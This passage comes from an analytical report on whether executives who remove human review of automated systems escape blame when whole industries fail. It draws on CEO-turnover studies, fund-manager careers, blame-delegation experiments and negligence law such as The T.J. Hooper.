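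A board might dismiss a chief executive for a loss that every competitor suffered because large firms help to cause their industry's troubles, for instance by starting a price war. But when Jenter and Kanaan looked only at firms with less than 1 per cent of their industry's market value, dismissals still rose in industry downturns. Bad times might also reveal more about a chief executive, or demand different skills. One might then expect a larger effect on new chief executives, about whom the board has more to learn, but Jenter and Kanaan found no such difference. Boards may also mistake bad luck for bad management. Share prices didn't show which explanation was right, because investors reacted about the same to dismissals in bad times for an industry as in good times.

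Even when the whole industry fails, a board can see how well its own firm prepared, which seems important for oversight. Some firms will be able to switch the system off and find the affected customers within an hour, while at others nobody will remember how to do the work by hand. A board can therefore excuse an executive for a flaw that every firm shared but still dismiss them for a poor recovery.

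### Whether the industry effect is real

In *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015) doubted that boards punish chief executives for their industry's results at all. They studied 60,816 firm-years from 1991 to 2007, excluding banks and utilities. In the worst-performing fifth of industries, 11.4 per cent of chief executives left each year, compared with 11.6 per cent in the best-performing fifth. A firm's performance relative to its industry made a large difference, with 16.3 per cent leaving each year at the firms that did worst and 8.5 per cent at those that did best.

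Fee and colleagues then combined three definitions of a dismissal with three ways of measuring returns, which gave nine models. Only one showed a statistically significant industry effect. That model, the one most like Jenter and Kanaan's, counted a departure as a dismissal only if the press described it that way. It also used raw annual returns, so a few extreme years could heavily influence the result. The effect disappeared when they replaced the standard logit model with a linear one.

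Fee, Hadlock and colleagues tested whether the method itself could produce an industry effect. They simulated boards that fully discounted industry performance, then analysed the simulated dismissals using raw returns. With the broadest definition of a dismissal, about 26 per cent of 1,000 trials showed a significant industry effect where none existed, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. When they published the study three years later, they called the evidence for an industry effect "both weak and fragile" (Fee et al., 2018).

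Part of the dispute is about what counts as a dismissal. Boards seldom announce one, and Fee and colleagues suspect that journalists are more likely to call a departure forced when the firm is doing badly. In their data, the press reported forced departures at a rate of about 1 per cent a year, but nearly 5 per cent of chief executives at large firms left each year with a severance payment or something similar. Executives under 60 whose departures were not reported as forced were no more likely to find another top job than those whose departures were. Gentry and colleagues (2021) compared three earlier datasets that classified dismissals and found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.62 between them.

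Counting only open dismissals also makes failure look safer than it is. According to Jenter and Lewellen (2020), earlier studies had put the yearly chance of forced turnover only 2 to 6 percentage points higher for the worst tenth of performers than for the best tenth. Their paper, *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, drops the distinction between forced and voluntary departures and estimates that 38 to 55 per cent of all departures would not have happened if performance had been good. An executive weighing the risk of removing reviewers should therefore worry about a quiet retirement as well as a public sacking.

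The critics' result supports the claim about shared failure better than Jenter and Kanaan's does. If boards fully subtract the industry's results from the firm's, then a manager whose firm does exactly as badly as its peers is no more likely to be fired for it, as the claim supposes.

Fee and colleagues found one exception that survived their checks. During the financial crisis, chief executives of financial firms were more likely to leave when the financial industry did badly, and in 2008 they left at about twice the rate of the following three years. Banks can't account for all of Jenter and Kanaan's result, because an early version of their study found much the same with data ending in 2001. But the exception may be more informative about oversight than the general finding. Most of what moves an industry's share prices, such as interest rates or the price of oil, is outside its managers'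 control, whereas many of the banks' losses came from loans and securities that they and their competitors had chosen to make and hold. An industry that removed human review and then suffered a common failure would be more like the banks than like oil companies after a fall in prices.

Fee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the banks needed a different kind of leader or whether politicians and regulators wanted executives removed after the bailouts. Either would be bad for an executive who expected to be safe because other firms had made the same decision. A failure that might concern only the board and customers of one lender can lead legislators to intervene when it happens at ten.

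Boards can also change what they will tolerate. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* reports that forced departures rose from 18.7 per cent in 2017 to 36.8 per cent in 2018. exechange, which scores how likely it is that a departing chief executive was forced out, attributes the rise partly to pressure over performance and partly to boards' new intolerance of misconduct after the MeToo movement. An executive who drops review because everybody else has is betting that boards will still accept that excuse after the failure.

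### How many peers a board can see

Jayaraman, Milbourn and colleagues (2021) also responded to Jenter and Kanaan, accepting their approach but questioning their choice of peers. Two firms in the same standard industry category may sell quite different things, so in *Product Market Peers and Relative Performance Evaluation* they grouped firms by how similar their products are. Using these peers, they found that boards on average discounted part of the shared shock when deciding on both pay and forced turnover. Boards discounted more of it when a firm had more peers, and all of it when a firm had many.

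A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that half the variation in a firm's results comes from shocks it shares with its peers, and half from its own luck and management. A board that can see only one peer should attribute half of that peer's loss to a shared shock, because the other half probably reflects the peer's own problems. For $n$ similar peers, the right share of their average loss is

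$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

or nine-tenths for nine peers. If each peer lost 20 points, the board would excuse 10 points of its own firm's loss in the first case and 18 in the second.

Herding should protect managers most in crowded markets with similar products, if it protects them at all. A retail lender may have dozens of close competitors, so an executive there could expect a fairly complete excuse if they all failed together. A firm that builds robotaxis has only a handful. Even if it copied its one serious rival closely and both failed at the same time, its board could still be unsure whether the problem was the technology or the management.

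The three studies suggest that boards are unlikely to punish executives fully for losses shared across the industry, at least when they judge performance by share price. The findings differ on whether boards punish executives for such losses at all. In the example above, the difference between a small penalty and a moderate one is enough to change the executive's decision, so this evidence can't establish how strong the incentive to follow the herd would be.

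### Penalties for unusual decisions

This evidence concerns results, and a board that dismisses a chief executive after a bad year may have no opinion about whether the executive's decisions were conventional. But the claim is partly about decisions, since Keynes's unconventional investor gets into trouble for the choice itself. To test that part, researchers need to compare people who achieved the same results in different ways.

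Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, could do this because a fund's returns and holdings are on record. They followed 453 managers of American share funds from 1992 to 1994. They counted a manager as "terminated" if he or she left the fund and didn't go on to manage more money elsewhere. By this measure 15.5 per cent of managers were terminated each year, though some of them surely left by choice.

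Poor returns increased the risk of losing the job much more for younger managers. A manager of average age, about 44, whose return was ten percentage points below the average manager's was about 7 percentage points more likely to lose the position. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points. This fits Holmstrom's model, in which a bad result counts most against a person when employers know little about them. Chevalier and Ellison note, however, that older managers may be harder to remove.

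For managers under 45, losses also mattered far more than gains. Each percentage point below the market raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 points, but each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. Suppose a young manager whose return would otherwise match the market could make a bet equally likely to gain or lose five points. Losing would raise the chance of termination by 8.6 points and winning would lower it by 1.6, an average increase of 3.5 points. This manager has a good reason to stay close to the market even if nobody minds unusual portfolios. For older managers, the relationship between returns and termination was much flatter, and such a bet would not have raised their chance of termination on average.

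Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether holding an unusual portfolio itself made a manager more likely to be terminated. They measured how far each fund's mix of sectors, such as technology or energy, and its fund-specific risk differed from the average for similar funds. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure added to the chance of termination, after allowing for the fund's returns.

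| Manager and type of unusual portfolio | Fund trailed the market | Fund beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, unusual sectors | +4.5 points | +2.0 points |
| Aged 35, unusual risk | +5.5 points | +1.0 point |
| Aged 45, unusual sectors | +2.7 points | +0.4 points |
| Aged 45, unusual risk | +2.0 points | −2.2 points |

Only the figures of 4.5, 5.5 and 2.7 are statistically distinguishable from zero. So there is good evidence that managers who failed unconventionally fared worse than managers who failed just as badly with ordinary portfolios. The evidence is weak for the other half of Keynes's claim, that unconventional success doesn't help either. The figures for young managers fit that claim, but they could easily be due to chance.

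As these incentives would suggest, younger managers took less fund-specific risk and held more conventional portfolios than older managers did.

The best-known manager in the study is Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. Critics in the press attacked him for concentrating on technology shares in 1995, although Magellan beat 80 per cent of growth funds that year. In 1996 he moved into cash and bonds, trailed the market by six points and left. Chevalier and Ellison quote the New York Times, which said the problem was "not his underperformance, but how he did it". The episode did not end his career, as he opened a hedge fund that November.

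Vinik's case also suggests caution, because people who buy a growth fund expect it to hold growth shares and may be angry to learn that it holds bonds. Fund companies might therefore punish a manager with an unusual portfolio for breaking a promise to customers, not because they doubt the manager's ability. A bank makes a similar promise when it tells customers that a person checks every loan refusal, but a software company whose customers never asked who reviews the code has made no such promise.

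Oversight is also harder for outsiders to observe than a fund's choice of sectors, which anyone can look up. Few people outside a firm know how many reviewers it employs, or whether they have time to read what they approve. An unusual decision about oversight may therefore go unnoticed until something fails and investigators compare the firm with its competitors. The executive would then be penalized for the result and the decision at once, much as in the left-hand column of the table. The penalty for an unusual decision would also apply to an executive who kept human review after everyone else had dropped it, if costs then got out of hand.

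### When the pressure moved to experienced managers

These findings come from three years in the early 1990s. *Three Essays in Financial Economics* (Chung, 2017) used data up to 2014 and found that the age pattern had reversed. Before 2000, poor performance was more likely to lead to termination for inexperienced managers, as Chevalier and Ellison had found. Afterwards, a fall in risk-adjusted returns raised an experienced manager's chance of termination about six times as much as an inexperienced one's. The overall termination rate also rose from about 7 per cent a year in the earlier period to about 14 per cent in the later one.

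Behaviour changed in the same direction. Chung measured risk by how far a fund's returns strayed from a benchmark, and found that managers on average strayed less after 2000. Inexperienced managers, who had once been more cautious than experienced ones, now took more risk. Chung attributes the general decline in risk partly to investors, who no longer put as much new money into the best funds.

The reversal undermines any general rule that young managers follow the herd, but it strengthens the claim's first premise of four, that careers affect decisions. If youth itself caused timidity, young managers should have stayed timid after 2000. Instead, caution moved to the group whose jobs had become less secure. When a firm considers removing human review, an executive's age is therefore probably a poor guide to what they will do. Knowing whose job depends on the result would be more useful. However,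 Chung's figures on termination concern returns and investors' money, so they don't show whether the separate penalty for unusual portfolios also moved to experienced managers.

Fund managers can also lose their jobs in a bad year without anyone blaming them. Chevalier and Ellison found that managers with the same performance against the market were most likely to be terminated in 1994, the industry's worst year of the three, and least likely in 1993, its best. They mention a fund company that laid off two managers in early 1995 as less money came into the industry. If a common failure drives customers away from automated lending, lenders may close departments and dismiss the people who ran them, whether or not they were competent. Being blameless would help those people find new work, but fewer employers would be hiring.

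### Three chief executives

Charles Prince of Citigroup is the obvious example of a manager who failed alongside his peers. In July 2007 he told the Financial Times that as long as the music was playing, a bank had to "get up and dance". He was talking about loans for corporate buyouts, but he resigned that November over subprime mortgages, when Citigroup announced that it expected to write off another $8 billion to $11 billion on investments linked to them. Stan O'Neal had left Merrill Lynch days earlier after similar losses. Jamie Dimon at JPMorgan Chase and Lloyd Blankfein at Goldman Sachs, whose banks came through the crisis in better shape, kept their jobs. This is close to Jenter and Kanaan's finding that an industry's bad year most increases the risk of dismissal for CEOs who do worse than their peers.

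Kyle Vogt, the chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, resigned in November 2023 after a failure that its competitor Waymo did not share. The month before, another car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco, and the Cruise car then dragged her along the street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, while Waymo kept running driverless cars in the same city. Vogt could argue that Waymo had also put driverless cars on the road, but this did not save his job when only Cruise had failed. It isn't clear that the crash alone would have forced him out, however, because the regulator also accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging.

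Rich Barton of Zillow also failed largely alone, but he kept his job. In November 2021 the property website announced that it would close its business of buying and reselling houses, which relied on an algorithm to predict prices, and cut about a quarter of its staff. Opendoor, a competitor that also used algorithms to price houses, stayed in business. Barton remained chief executive until 2024. He was a co-founder whose shares carried extra votes, which made him hard to remove. Jenter and Kanaan estimate that chief executives who owned more than 5 per cent of their firm were dismissed at less than half the usual rate.

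Prince lost his job even though other banks also had losses, and Barton kept his even though his company's competitors had no similar losses. The claim that shared failure protects managers predicts the opposite. These two cases don't refute it, because the losses differed in size and the executives differed in their power over their boards. No case can show whether Prince would have left sooner, or with less money, if Citigroup had lost the same amount while other banks prospered. Well-known cases are also a biased sample, because they leave out executives who removed a safeguard and never had a failure, as well as those whose failures stayed private.

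Most of the cases and statistics concern chief executives, although the person who removes human review often works a level or two below. Kervin (2026), in *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong*, reports a survey by the communications company 8x8 in which 52 per cent of technology leaders held the chief information officer accountable for errors by AI agents, even when someone else controlled the agents. The survey measured blame rather than dismissals, and it didn't distinguish errors at one firm from errors at many. Still, it suggests that the person who ran the system may not be safe just because the chief executive keeps their job.

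## How people assign blame when a machine made the decision

In an experiment, researchers can test whether handing a decision to a machine shifts the blame for it, because they can keep the harm the same and change only who or what made the decision. They can't tell this from dismissal records, since firms automate for many reasons and fail in different ways.

### Handing an unfair choice to someone else

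In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by letting students in Zurich take money from one another. Each group had a decider, a delegate and two receivers. The decider could split 20 points equally, or give nine points each to the decider and the delegate and only one to each receiver. The decider could also hand this choice to the delegate. One receiver, picked at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven from the others.

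Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If they delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31, while the delegate lost 3.96. Delegating reduced the decider's punishment for the same outcome by about 70 per cent, and many deciders seem to have expected this. Only 17 per cent delegated when receivers could not punish, compared with 56 per cent when they could. Receivers did not become harsher with experience, and in groups that played ten rounds, the share of deciders who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first half to 66 per cent in the second.

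Punishment also depended heavily on luck. A decider whose delegate turned out to be fair lost just 0.24 points, despite making the same decision as one whose delegate was unfair. An executive who drops human review can likewise expect little blame while nothing goes wrong, even if the decision was reckless.

In another version, deciders could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. This is closer to automation than delegating to a person is, because nobody can punish a die. Deciders lost 2.98 points to punishment when the die picked the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. Using the die therefore reduced their punishment by about a third, roughly half the reduction they got by delegating to a person.

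### When the delegate is a machine

A die has no skill, but firms usually automate a task because the system does it well. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) therefore used an algorithm that was as good at the task as the participants. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten visual puzzles and then choose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards another participant's pay. Some could delegate to another person and the rest to the algorithm. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 units (€4).

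After a failure, deciders who had delegated to a person received 8.26 units on average, and those who had relied on their own work received 7.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the algorithm group, those who had delegated received 12.96 and those who had relied on their own work received 8.53, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a machine seemed to soften the response to failure, and it did not reduce the reward for success.

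The evidence is weaker than it looks because Feier and colleagues tested each group separately, without testing whether the difference between the 4.4-unit benefit of delegating to the algorithm and the 1.0-unit benefit of delegating to a person was statistically significant. A rough calculation from their published results suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The average response to failure was also a reward in every case, so the experiment measured differences in generosity more than differences in blame.

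Surprisingly, delegating to a person helped the decider a lot in Zurich but hardly at all in Germany. In Zurich, the delegate chose to be greedy, and receivers could punish the delegate for it. In the German experiment, the delegate got a puzzle wrong, and participants could change only the decider's pay. A faulty AI system is more like the delegate who got the puzzle wrong than the one who chose to be greedy.

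*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl that found the opposite of leniency. Participants could delegate a decision that affected someone else to either a person or an algorithm that reproduced human choices. About 73 per cent chose the person, and impartial observers rewarded that choice more generously whatever the outcome. Perhaps observers thought it careless to choose a machine when a person was available. This experiment is the closer parallel to an executive who replaces human reviewers, because that executive also chooses a machine over available people.

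Kirchkamp and Strobel studied how responsible people feel for their own decisions. Participants decided alone, with another person, or with a computer that chose the selfish option as often as earlier participants had. When two deciders shared the decision, the selfish option took effect only if both chose it. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who decided alone felt about 14 points more responsible for the outcome than people who shared the decision with another person. Sharing the decision with a computer instead of a person made no detectable difference to how guilty participants felt or how responsible they felt for the outcome. An executive may therefore feel less responsible for a decision made partly by a machine, but the board may still hold the executive just as responsible.

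People may also behave worse when a machine acts for them. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. Over 80 per cent cheated when they gave the machine a general goal, and fewer did when they had to set explicit rules. An executive who tells a system to keep refund costs down, without saying how, can similarly avoid asking what it will do.

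When a machine only gives advice, the content of the advice seems to matter more than its source. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish people less if they had received selfish advice and more if they had been advised to be generous. They considered selfish people more responsible when the advice they followed came from an AI rather than a person, but punished them about equally. An executive who ignored a warning should therefore expect harsher treatment whether it came from a risk officer or from software.

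These experiments give an executive little reason to count on being blamed less for a decision made by a machine. Using a machine reduced deciders' punishment in the die version and perhaps in the puzzle experiment, but observers in Gogoll and Uhl's experiment were less generous to people who chose a machine over a person.

### Doctors who overrule the machine

Removing human review when peers have kept it both departs from normal practice and relies on a machine, and people might blame each separately. Studies of medical malpractice can separate the two. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the recommendation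 or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

| | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Rejecting the AI's advice lowered the rating by 1.22 points at either dose. Giving the nonstandard dose lowered it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Doctors were therefore blamed more for ignoring the AI than for departing from normal practice. A doctor who gave the nonstandard dose on the AI's advice was rated higher than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose.

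These results don't suggest much algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. But whenever the doctor in the story rejected the AI's advice, the doctor's own choice harmed the patient, so the AI appeared to have been right. The 1.22 points may partly be a penalty for ignoring good advice, which participants might also have imposed if the advice had come from a colleague.

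Participants' views of what was reasonable also resembled their views of what most doctors would do. Tobia and colleagues therefore predicted that doctors would have even more reason to follow AI advice as its use became more common. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study with Americans and Germans from 2023 to 2024. The table shows how many points each choice took off a doctor's rating on average.

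| Participants | Rejecting the AI | Giving the nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| American adults, 2023 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In the United States, both penalties fell by more than half in three years, although AI was becoming more common. The drop doesn't fit the prediction, but small changes in the question or the sample could have contributed to it.

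The German doctors may be the best guide to how a board would react, because they were judging a fellow professional. They penalised a doctor for rejecting the AI, but their penalty for the nonstandard dose was small and could have been due to chance. With only 248 doctors, the study could have missed a moderate penalty. Courts have their own rules about whether common practice is a defence, but these ratings suggest that following common practice reduces blame only modestly.

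The story about the cancer patient only partly resembles an executive's decision. The standard dose is what most doctors give, so it resembles common practice, but participants did not learn whether other doctors' patients had also come to harm. None of the experiments described here varied what competitors had done. To test the claim about shared failure directly, researchers could describe a manager who removed human review and a severe failure that followed, and vary whether rival firms had also removed theirs. They would also need to vary whether the rivals had failed, because following common practice and failing alongside others could reduce blame by different amounts.

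People blamed a radiologist for missing a brain bleed slightly less when an AI system had missed it too, but much more when the AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

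Among participants who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, half sided with the patient. That share fell to a third among those who were also told how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Bernstein suggests that without this information, people tend to think AI gets everything right.

A human reviewer has good reason to agree with the system. A reviewer who misses an error that the system also missed receives about as much blame as someone who makes the error without AI, but a reviewer who wrongly overrules the system receives more. Some workers may still override an algorithm to look competent, but one who fears blame will usually approve its output. A firm could keep all its reviewers and still gradually lose much of what they contribute.

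Changing the order of work can reduce this pressure. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team gave 282 people a case in which the AI correctly flagged bleeding but the radiologist still saw none. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. According to the health-care journal AJMC (2026), a second reading may not help when the AI itself misses the problem. Reading every scan twice also takes time that firms usually hope to save by automating.

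### Keeping a person to take the blame

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take most of the blame despite having had little control over the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technological system.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for some important water levels, and misleading readings convinced the operators that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began, but kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error. The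 presidential commission found deeper problems at the plant, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she probably had more chance to prevent the accident than the operators at Three Mile Island did.

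Well-known accidents can't show how often operators take the blame, and Feier and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed humans who monitored an AI system less than humans who worked alone. Those operators could still get more blame than their limited control justifies. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people treat even simple AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, but give active assistants more credit than blame. The user may therefore lose more of the praise for a success than of the blame for a failure.

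Elish writes that a person can become a moral crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally". An executive who understood this might keep a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. Suppose a firm replaces a team of refund reviewers with one clerk, who must handle 1,000 refund requests in an eight-hour day, or one every 29 seconds. The clerk has the authority to refuse a refund but not enough time to judge it. The firm has therefore lost human oversight, though it can still truthfully tell customers that a person approves every refund.

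Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that helps explain why such a post might be worth its wages to the executive. If $\Delta p_i$ is the amount by which person $i$'s choice raised the chance of harm, that person's share of the responsibility is

$$R_i = \frac{\Delta p_i}{\sum_j \Delta p_j}.$$

The measure counts only people's choices, so bad luck does not reduce anyone's share of the blame. In experiments, it explained punishment better than measures based on outcomes or intentions.

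Suppose people expect a serious refund error to reach customers in 2 per cent of years, and cutting the team to one clerk raises this to 3 per cent. An error then occurs, and the clerk approves it. People think the clerk catches half of all errors, so they see the approval as raising the chance of harm from 50 to 100 per cent. The executive contributed 1 percentage point and the clerk 50, which makes the executive's share of the responsibility about 2 per cent. Without a clerk, the executive would have been the only person whose choice raised the risk, and would have borne all the responsibility.

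People blame deciders more than this formula predicts. Deciders in Zurich still took about a quarter of the combined punishment after a delegate chose the unfair split. But a delegate may not need much real power to draw blame away from the decider. Feier and colleagues cite one experiment in which deciders shifted blame to an effectively powerless delegate, and another in which the decision to delegate had already ruled out a fair outcome.

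This could let an executive weaken review without waiting for peers to do so. In the earlier made-up example, an executive who removed review while competitors kept it saved 1 unit a year but added 2 percentage points to the chance of a 100-unit penalty. If removing every reviewer reduced that penalty as much as the die did in Zurich, to about 64 units, the added expected loss would be 1.3 units a year and the executive would keep the team. If leaving one powerless clerk in place reduced it as much as a human delegate did, to about 31 units, the added expected loss would be 0.6 units a year. The executive would then cut the team even if the clerk's wages reduced the saving to 0.8 units and every competitor still reviewed properly.

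Points in a laboratory game are a poor measure of what happens to a career. The plan could also backfire, because a board that learned the clerk had 29 seconds per refund might well blame the executive more than if there had been no clerk. Much would depend on whether investigators asked who had approved the refund or who had set the workload.

### Distrust of systems that did not fail

One firm's AI failure can also affect other firms that use AI. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services such as disability and unemployment benefits. When participants learned that one algorithm had failed, they became more likely to expect a different algorithm to fail. Learning that one official had failed had a smaller effect on what they expected of another official.

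Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems are much alike, whereas people differ. They point out that the belief is often wrong, because government agencies buy systems from various suppliers or build their own. Michigan, for example, used a system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud. Someone who read about it might distrust another state's system even if the two had nothing in common.

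People may nevertheless be gentler with the organisation that failed. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi in which people reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm. If both findings hold for companies that drop human review, some of the damage will fall on other firms that use AI instead of the firm that failed.

Common practice could be a better excuse for an executive if people assume that all automated systems are alike. When one automated lender fails and its peers do not, its board may compare the firms and blame the executive. Customers who think the systems are all alike may instead conclude that automated lending is unsafe, and so put less of the blame on that executive. A board would usually know more than the lender's customers, but it might make the same assumption if it knew little about the technology.

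The other lenders could lose customers without having made any mistake. Their executives' results would fall together, so boards that judge managers against their peers should show some leniency. The executives might still have to explain why they run the same kind of system without human reviewers. Longoni and colleagues measured trust and willingness to use services, not blame for managers, so their findings don't show how well such an explanation would work.

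An executive who drops review therefore also puts competitors' business at risk, but has no reason to count that cost when deciding.

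## Whether following industry practice is a defence in law

An executive whose automated system has harmed someone may tell the board that every competitor worked the same way, and the firm's lawyers may argue the same in court. Under the leading American ruling, which concerned two tugboats, this argument helps the firm in most negligence cases but isn't a complete defence.

### The tugs without radios

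In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T. J. Hooper* left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three barges of coal. At about midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The wind rose to a gale the next day, and each tug lost its last barge off the New Jersey coast. The owners of the barges and the coal sued. In *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a federal appeal court held that the barges had been unseaworthy. It was harder to decide whether the tugs were also at fault.

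Four other tugs in the area heard radio forecasts of stronger winds and anchored safely, according to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a summary for law students. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* carried only their crews' private radios, which did not work.

The tugs' owner had broken no law about radios, and only one towing company supplied them to its tugs. Courts had sometimes treated the lack of a custom as a complete defence, but Judge Learned Hand did not. In a passage excerpted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, he accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence. But he said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must decide what is required. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the court held the owner liable.

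Hand added that this industry had no custom at all, because some tugs had radios and some didn't, so he never had to condemn a practice that a whole industry shared. In Quimbee's account, a witness for the tugs' own side testified that 90 per cent of coastal tugs had radios, though most of these sets presumably belonged to crews. Later courts still adopted the broad principle. Go Syfert's database entry *The Tj Hooper* lists an Ohio appeal court that quoted it in 1999 in litigation over a train derailment.

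Hand's reasoning about a divided industry may matter more for automation. He wrote that if some firms have thought a device necessary, a court can at least conclude that they were right and the others "too slack". Suppose nine of ten hospitals stop having people check an automated dosing system and the tenth keeps the checks. A patient harmed by the system at one of the nine can cite the tenth hospital's practice as evidence that the checks were necessary.

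Human reviewers cost far more than a radio, however. In 1947, in another case about a barge, Hand proposed a test that takes cost into account. A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

$$B < P\,L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the chance of an accident that it would remove, and $L$ is the harm the accident would do. Suppose reviewers cost $600,000 a year and prevent a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $50 million accident. The expected harm is $1 million, so the firm should keep them. If a better system cuts that chance to 1 per cent, the expected harm is $500,000 and the firm may let them go.

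This formula doesn't include what competitors do. $L$ is the victim's loss, which, unlike the career penalty in the earlier example, is the same no matter how many firms made the same choice.

Industry practice still counts as evidence. A firm that did what its competitors did can argue that nobody thought the danger was serious, or that the precaution was impractical. If it was the only firm to drop a common precaution, it has to explain why. The law therefore gives executives some reason to do what other firms do, though less than a complete defence would.

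Negligence law also covers only some of the harm that automated systems do, mainly injury and damage to property. American customers who lose only money usually have to rely on a contract or a statute, so Hand's ruling matters more to a hospital or a robotaxi company than to a firm that automates refunds.

### Doctors and the defence of custom

Doctors could rely on custom as a defence for much longer than tug owners could. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, explain that a patient traditionally had to show that the doctor had departed from generally accepted practice. Many courts also compared doctors only with others in the same or a similar community. The patient needed another doctor to testify about what was normal, and doctors were reluctant to testify against their colleagues.

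*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is a famous exception. The Supreme Court of Washington accepted that the national standard among eye specialists was not to test patients under 40 routinely for glaucoma. It still held the defendants liable because the test was cheap and the damage severe, and it cited the tugboat ruling. Many lawyers criticised the decision, and no other court followed it directly.

States have since moved away from medical custom more gradually. Froomkin and colleagues quote a count from 2000 in which a dozen states had expressly stopped deferring to medical custom, and nine more had restated their standard in terms of a reasonable doctor. By 2009 almost half the states used a standard of reasonable care. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved a restatement of malpractice law that also moves away from strict reliance on custom.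 Following custom is still a stronger defence for a doctor than for a tug owner, but how much stronger depends on the state.

Froomkin and colleagues cite research in which doctors' use of new treatments moved towards the national average after their states adopted a national standard. This is some of the better evidence that professionals respond to what the law treats as normal, although it concerns treatments and not the supervision of machines.

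Normal practice can also change quickly. In 1910 a Washington court heard that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and it would not treat the lack of one as automatic proof of negligence. By 1961 the need to X-ray injuries was clearly established. Courts can also be slow to abandon a technology. Early studies suggested that electronically monitoring babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths. Later studies undermined this, but patients kept winning verdicts against doctors who hadn't used monitoring properly or at all.

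Judging hospitals by normal practice therefore favours human review at first, because a hospital that removes it before others do has departed from that practice. Once most hospitals rely on the machine alone, keeping human reviewers becomes the departure. If a doctor at a hospital that kept them overrules the machine's correct diagnosis and the patient dies, the family's lawyer will ask why the hospital allowed doctors to do so.

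### From a duty to use the machine to a machine alone

Froomkin and colleagues argue that liability could push medicine all the way to this point. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Machine learning becomes demonstrably better than doctors at some kinds of diagnosis.
2. A hospital that doesn't use it is then negligent, much as it would be if it didn't X-ray a broken leg. Because a hospital can send scans to a system elsewhere, few can plead that the equipment is too expensive.
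3. A doctor who overrules the machine and turns out to be wrong is easy to sue. A doctor who wrongly agrees with it is not, because the machine's answer has become the standard.
4. Doctors stop overruling the machine, insurers discourage them from trying, and hospitals save money by dropping them.

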